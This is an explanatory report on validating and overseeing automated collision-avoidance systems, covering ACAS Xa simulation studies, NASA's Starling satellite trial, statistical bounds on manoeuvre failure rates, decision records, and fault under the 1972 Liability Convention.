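Resolution advisories are too rare for flight trials to produce many. In core European airspace, pilots receive one about every 7,259 flight hours, according to an estimate cited in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European research on air traffic management, gives this rarity as a reason for generating encounters by computer.

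EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how its analysts compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II:

1. They collected more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from six air traffic control organisations. Where they had a record of an advisory, they removed its effect from the aircraft's path.
2. They used the data to build a statistical model of European traffic, which generated new pairs of flight paths starting about a minute before closest approach.
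3. They simulated each pair with both systems. The simulated pilots normally took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and 2.5 seconds to respond to a later one.
4. They counted near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The safety comparison used encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa's safety benefit over TCAS II was 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

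ACAS Xa has some weaknesses that the averages don't show. TCAS II was more effective when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II, though EUROCONTROL found that this did not reduce safety. EUROCONTROL recommends telling pilots in training that they will not get an advisory in some very close encounters. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) then proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace.

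An earlier assessment shows why testers should simulate special situations separately. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not explicitly modelled such approaches when they optimised the system. Some of the tests also included deliberate mistakes by pilots and controllers. The developers went through six rounds of testing and adjustment. (The article gives the overall safety gain as both 47% and 54%. Its risk figures, 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, imply a reduction of 46%, so 54% is probably the share of the risk that remained.)

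Assumptions about pilot behaviour can matter more than the choice of system. For *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, the Dutch centre generated sets of 50,000 encounters that would end in a near collision if nobody acted. It simulated each encounter 20 times with different sensor errors and, in some tests, different pilot responses. The table gives the range across both systems and four types of flight path.

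| Pilots' behaviour | Encounters that still ended in a near collision |
|---|---|
| Always respond in the standard way | 0% to 0.39% |
| 10% ignore the first advisory but usually follow a later one | 0.12% to 0.95% |
| 10% ignore the first advisory and all later ones | 1.03% to 2.11% |

Older assessments usually combined results from simulated encounters in which both pilots responded and encounters in which only one did. They left out encounters in which neither pilot responds. If each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory, neither responds in one encounter out of 100, and these encounters account for much of the risk in the bottom row.

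Repeating each encounter also matters. In one encounter where only one pilot responded, small sensor errors led to a near collision in 13 of 20 runs with TCAS II and five of 20 with ACAS Xa, so a tester who ran it only once could have concluded that either system was safe.

An operator simulating its satellites should include controllers who answer late or not at all, rather than assume that they always perform at their average. Suppose controllers answer 95% of alerts in normal conditions but only 60% during solar storms, which bring a tenth of all alerts but half of the dangerous ones. They would miss 8.5% of all alerts but 22.5% of the dangerous ones, so a simulation that used the average would seriously underestimate the risk.

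Random simulation may also take a long time to produce a rare failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, uses a learning program to search a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that leads to one. This is a good way to find faults before a trial, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur.

Simulations of ACAS Xa covered 30 billion flight hours, but EUROCONTROL notes that the validation of its tracking software used only tens of thousands of flight hours of data. Careful testing had missed two recent tracking-related faults in TCAS II equipment, which took more than a year to detect and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore wants ACAS Xa monitored for as long as it is in service. Satellite software needs the same continued monitoring, particularly the parts that receive and interpret other operators' data.

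### Safeguards in the Starling trial

The Starling trial added live satellites. Cannon lists a design assessment and a readiness assessment among the steps before the trial. According to Newman and Hejduk, the team then planned to test the parts separately, run the whole chain with live hardware and software, and finally begin the experiment.

The trial needed many conjunctions but no real danger, so Hejduk and colleagues planned to set the trigger well below the usual level of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With a trigger of one in a million, for example, the software could mishandle 100 conjunctions just above it and add only about 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. If there were still too few conjunctions, controllers could carefully lower the Starling satellites further into Starlink's orbits.

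The people with kill switches were to handle serious conjunctions by hand, and NASA's conjunction analysts monitored every conjunction in case the new process failed.

These precautions are sensible for a first trial, but they don't test the most difficult moment, when people have to take over a response the software has already started. A conjunction could begin with a collision probability of one in a million, and new tracking could raise it to 1 in 5,000 after the software had claimed the conjunction and planned a burn. People would then have to find out what commitments the software had sent the other operator and decide whether to keep its plan. An operator using a low trigger should rehearse that handover with a simulated rise in risk. It should also use the kill switch at least once during the trial, since monitoring alone won't show whether the switch works.

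### How many manoeuvres a test needs

If each manoeuvre has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in n independent manoeuvres is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 manoeuvres. An operator that has made 30,000 without a harmful one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of harmless manoeuvres needed for this level of confidence is about three divided by the rate.

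| Rate to rule out | Manoeuvres needed, none harmful | Time for Starlink at its 2026 rate | Time at 100 manoeuvres a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 hours | 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under 3 days | 30 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 26 days | 300 years |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 17 months | 6,000 years |

NASA reports one autonomous avoidance manoeuvre from Starling. That single success is very little evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

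Starlink's 26 days offer limited reassurance, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the fleet would still make about 21 harmful manoeuvres in six months. SpaceX therefore needs something closer to the bottom row. The formula also assumes that the manoeuvres are independent and typical of future ones. A fault that appears only in a solar storm could go unnoticed through 26 quiet days and then affect hundreds of satellites at once. The count should also restart after a major software update.

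A manoeuvre that increases the collision risk usually ends without a collision, so the operator has to recalculate the risk afterwards with better tracking to recognise that it was harmful. If this check catches only half of the harmful manoeuvres, the operator needs 60,000 manoeuvres with no harmful ones detected to support the original claim. If the check catches every harmful manoeuvre and finds one, the operator needs about 47,000 manoeuvres in total.

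A small operator can't prove a rate of 1 in 10,000 from its own flights. A hundred similar operators using the same software and sharing their results could do it in three years. Simulation is much faster, but 30,000 good results apply only to the mix of conjunctions in the simulator. The operator would do better to claim less and limit the damage a bad burn can do, for instance with the 5 mm/s limit in the earlier authority table.

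The same calculation applies to people. To rule out a 5% rate of failure to answer alerts within 30 minutes, an operator needs 59 successful drills in a row. At one drill a week, that takes more than a year, and the result may no longer hold if half the staff have changed by then.

### What a decision record must hold

Records make the later checks possible. In the example below, the software for the satellite from the earlier authority table plans a burn at 15:30 to avoid a fragment at 20:00.

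| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Data used | Conjunction message from the 07:00 screening, sent to the satellite at 10:30; predicted miss of 200 m, σ of 100 m |
| Newer data available elsewhere | Screening results that reached the ground at 15:00 but not the satellite |
| Options compared | No burn: risk of 7 in 10,000. Burn at 16:00: rejected because it would cause a new conjunction with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Burn at 17:00: 5.7 mm/s, remaining risk of 3 in a million |
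| Rule applied | Permission version 12, "act unless vetoed", signed by the mission manager |
| Who could have stopped it | Duty controller, until 16:35 |
| Whether that person knew | Alert sent at 16:31, opened at 16:38 |
| Result | Burn at 17:00; 5.7 mm/s ordered, 5.6 mm/s measured |

The times in the two rows before the last show that the controller opened the alert three minutes after the deadline, so nobody had a usable veto. Without those times, an investigator would conclude that the controller had allowed the burn. The second row shows that the satellite acted on eight-hour-old screening results while newer ones were waiting on the ground.

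The operator needs the same record when the software decides not to burn, and should keep the exact versions of the software and the permission. It can test a record by asking an engineer who wasn't involved to reconstruct the decision from it. If the same software produces a different burn from the same data, the record is incomplete. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle, since at one megabyte per record, six months of Starlink manoeuvres would fill about 200 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

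The Starling trial's shared board contains part of such a record, and Newman and Hejduk write that the plan was to let anyone view it. But viewers can't tell from a claim whether a person or a program made it, or who inside the company could have stopped the burn.

### Proving fault after a collision in orbit

The 1972 Liability Convention, a United Nations treaty, makes launching states liable for damage by their space objects. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If debris falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. If a satellite damages another state's satellite in orbit, its launching state is liable only if that state or persons for whom it is responsible were at fault.

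The Convention doesn't define fault. Claims go from government to government, so a company that loses a satellite needs a state to take up its case. If diplomacy fails, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. The Convention doesn't cover damage that a state's space object causes to its own nationals, who have to rely on national law.

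Fault is hard to show when several parties share a decision. Suppose company A understates its satellite's uncertainty, as in the earlier example, so that the calculated collision probability is 7 in a million instead of 7 in 10,000. Company B's software, bought from a supplier in a third country, correctly applies its threshold of 1 in 10,000 and does nothing, and the satellites collide.

Company A supplied the bad number but had no say in B's decision. Company B could have moved but had no warning that it should. The screening body passed on the data and had no duty to correct them. A's ephemeris looks like the clearest fault, but A's government could reply that B should have known the figures were unreliable and widened them. Who is at fault may depend on whether A had failed earlier accuracy checks and whether anyone had told B.

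A similar gap can exist inside one company. In the record above, the written rule names the controller as the person who could have stopped the burn. If that burn had caused a collision, it would be more important to ask why the mission manager signed a rule that gave the controller four minutes after the alert to decide. Whether the controller or the manager was responsible would matter a great deal to the controller, the software supplier and the insurers. It might matter little to a foreign government, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space.

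A common standard would help to establish fault, and licence conditions or the ISO standard on avoiding collisions could provide one. An operator could then show that it had followed accepted practice, or a claimant could show that the operator had not. Without one, the two sides would also have to argue about what a reasonable operator would have done, and they could easily disagree because thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds.

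Operators have a reason to keep poor records, because a state claiming compensation for a collision would normally have to prove fault, and missing evidence makes this harder. Licensing authorities should therefore make record-keeping a condition of the licence and require a copy to be stored outside the company, where nobody involved in the decision can change it after a collision.
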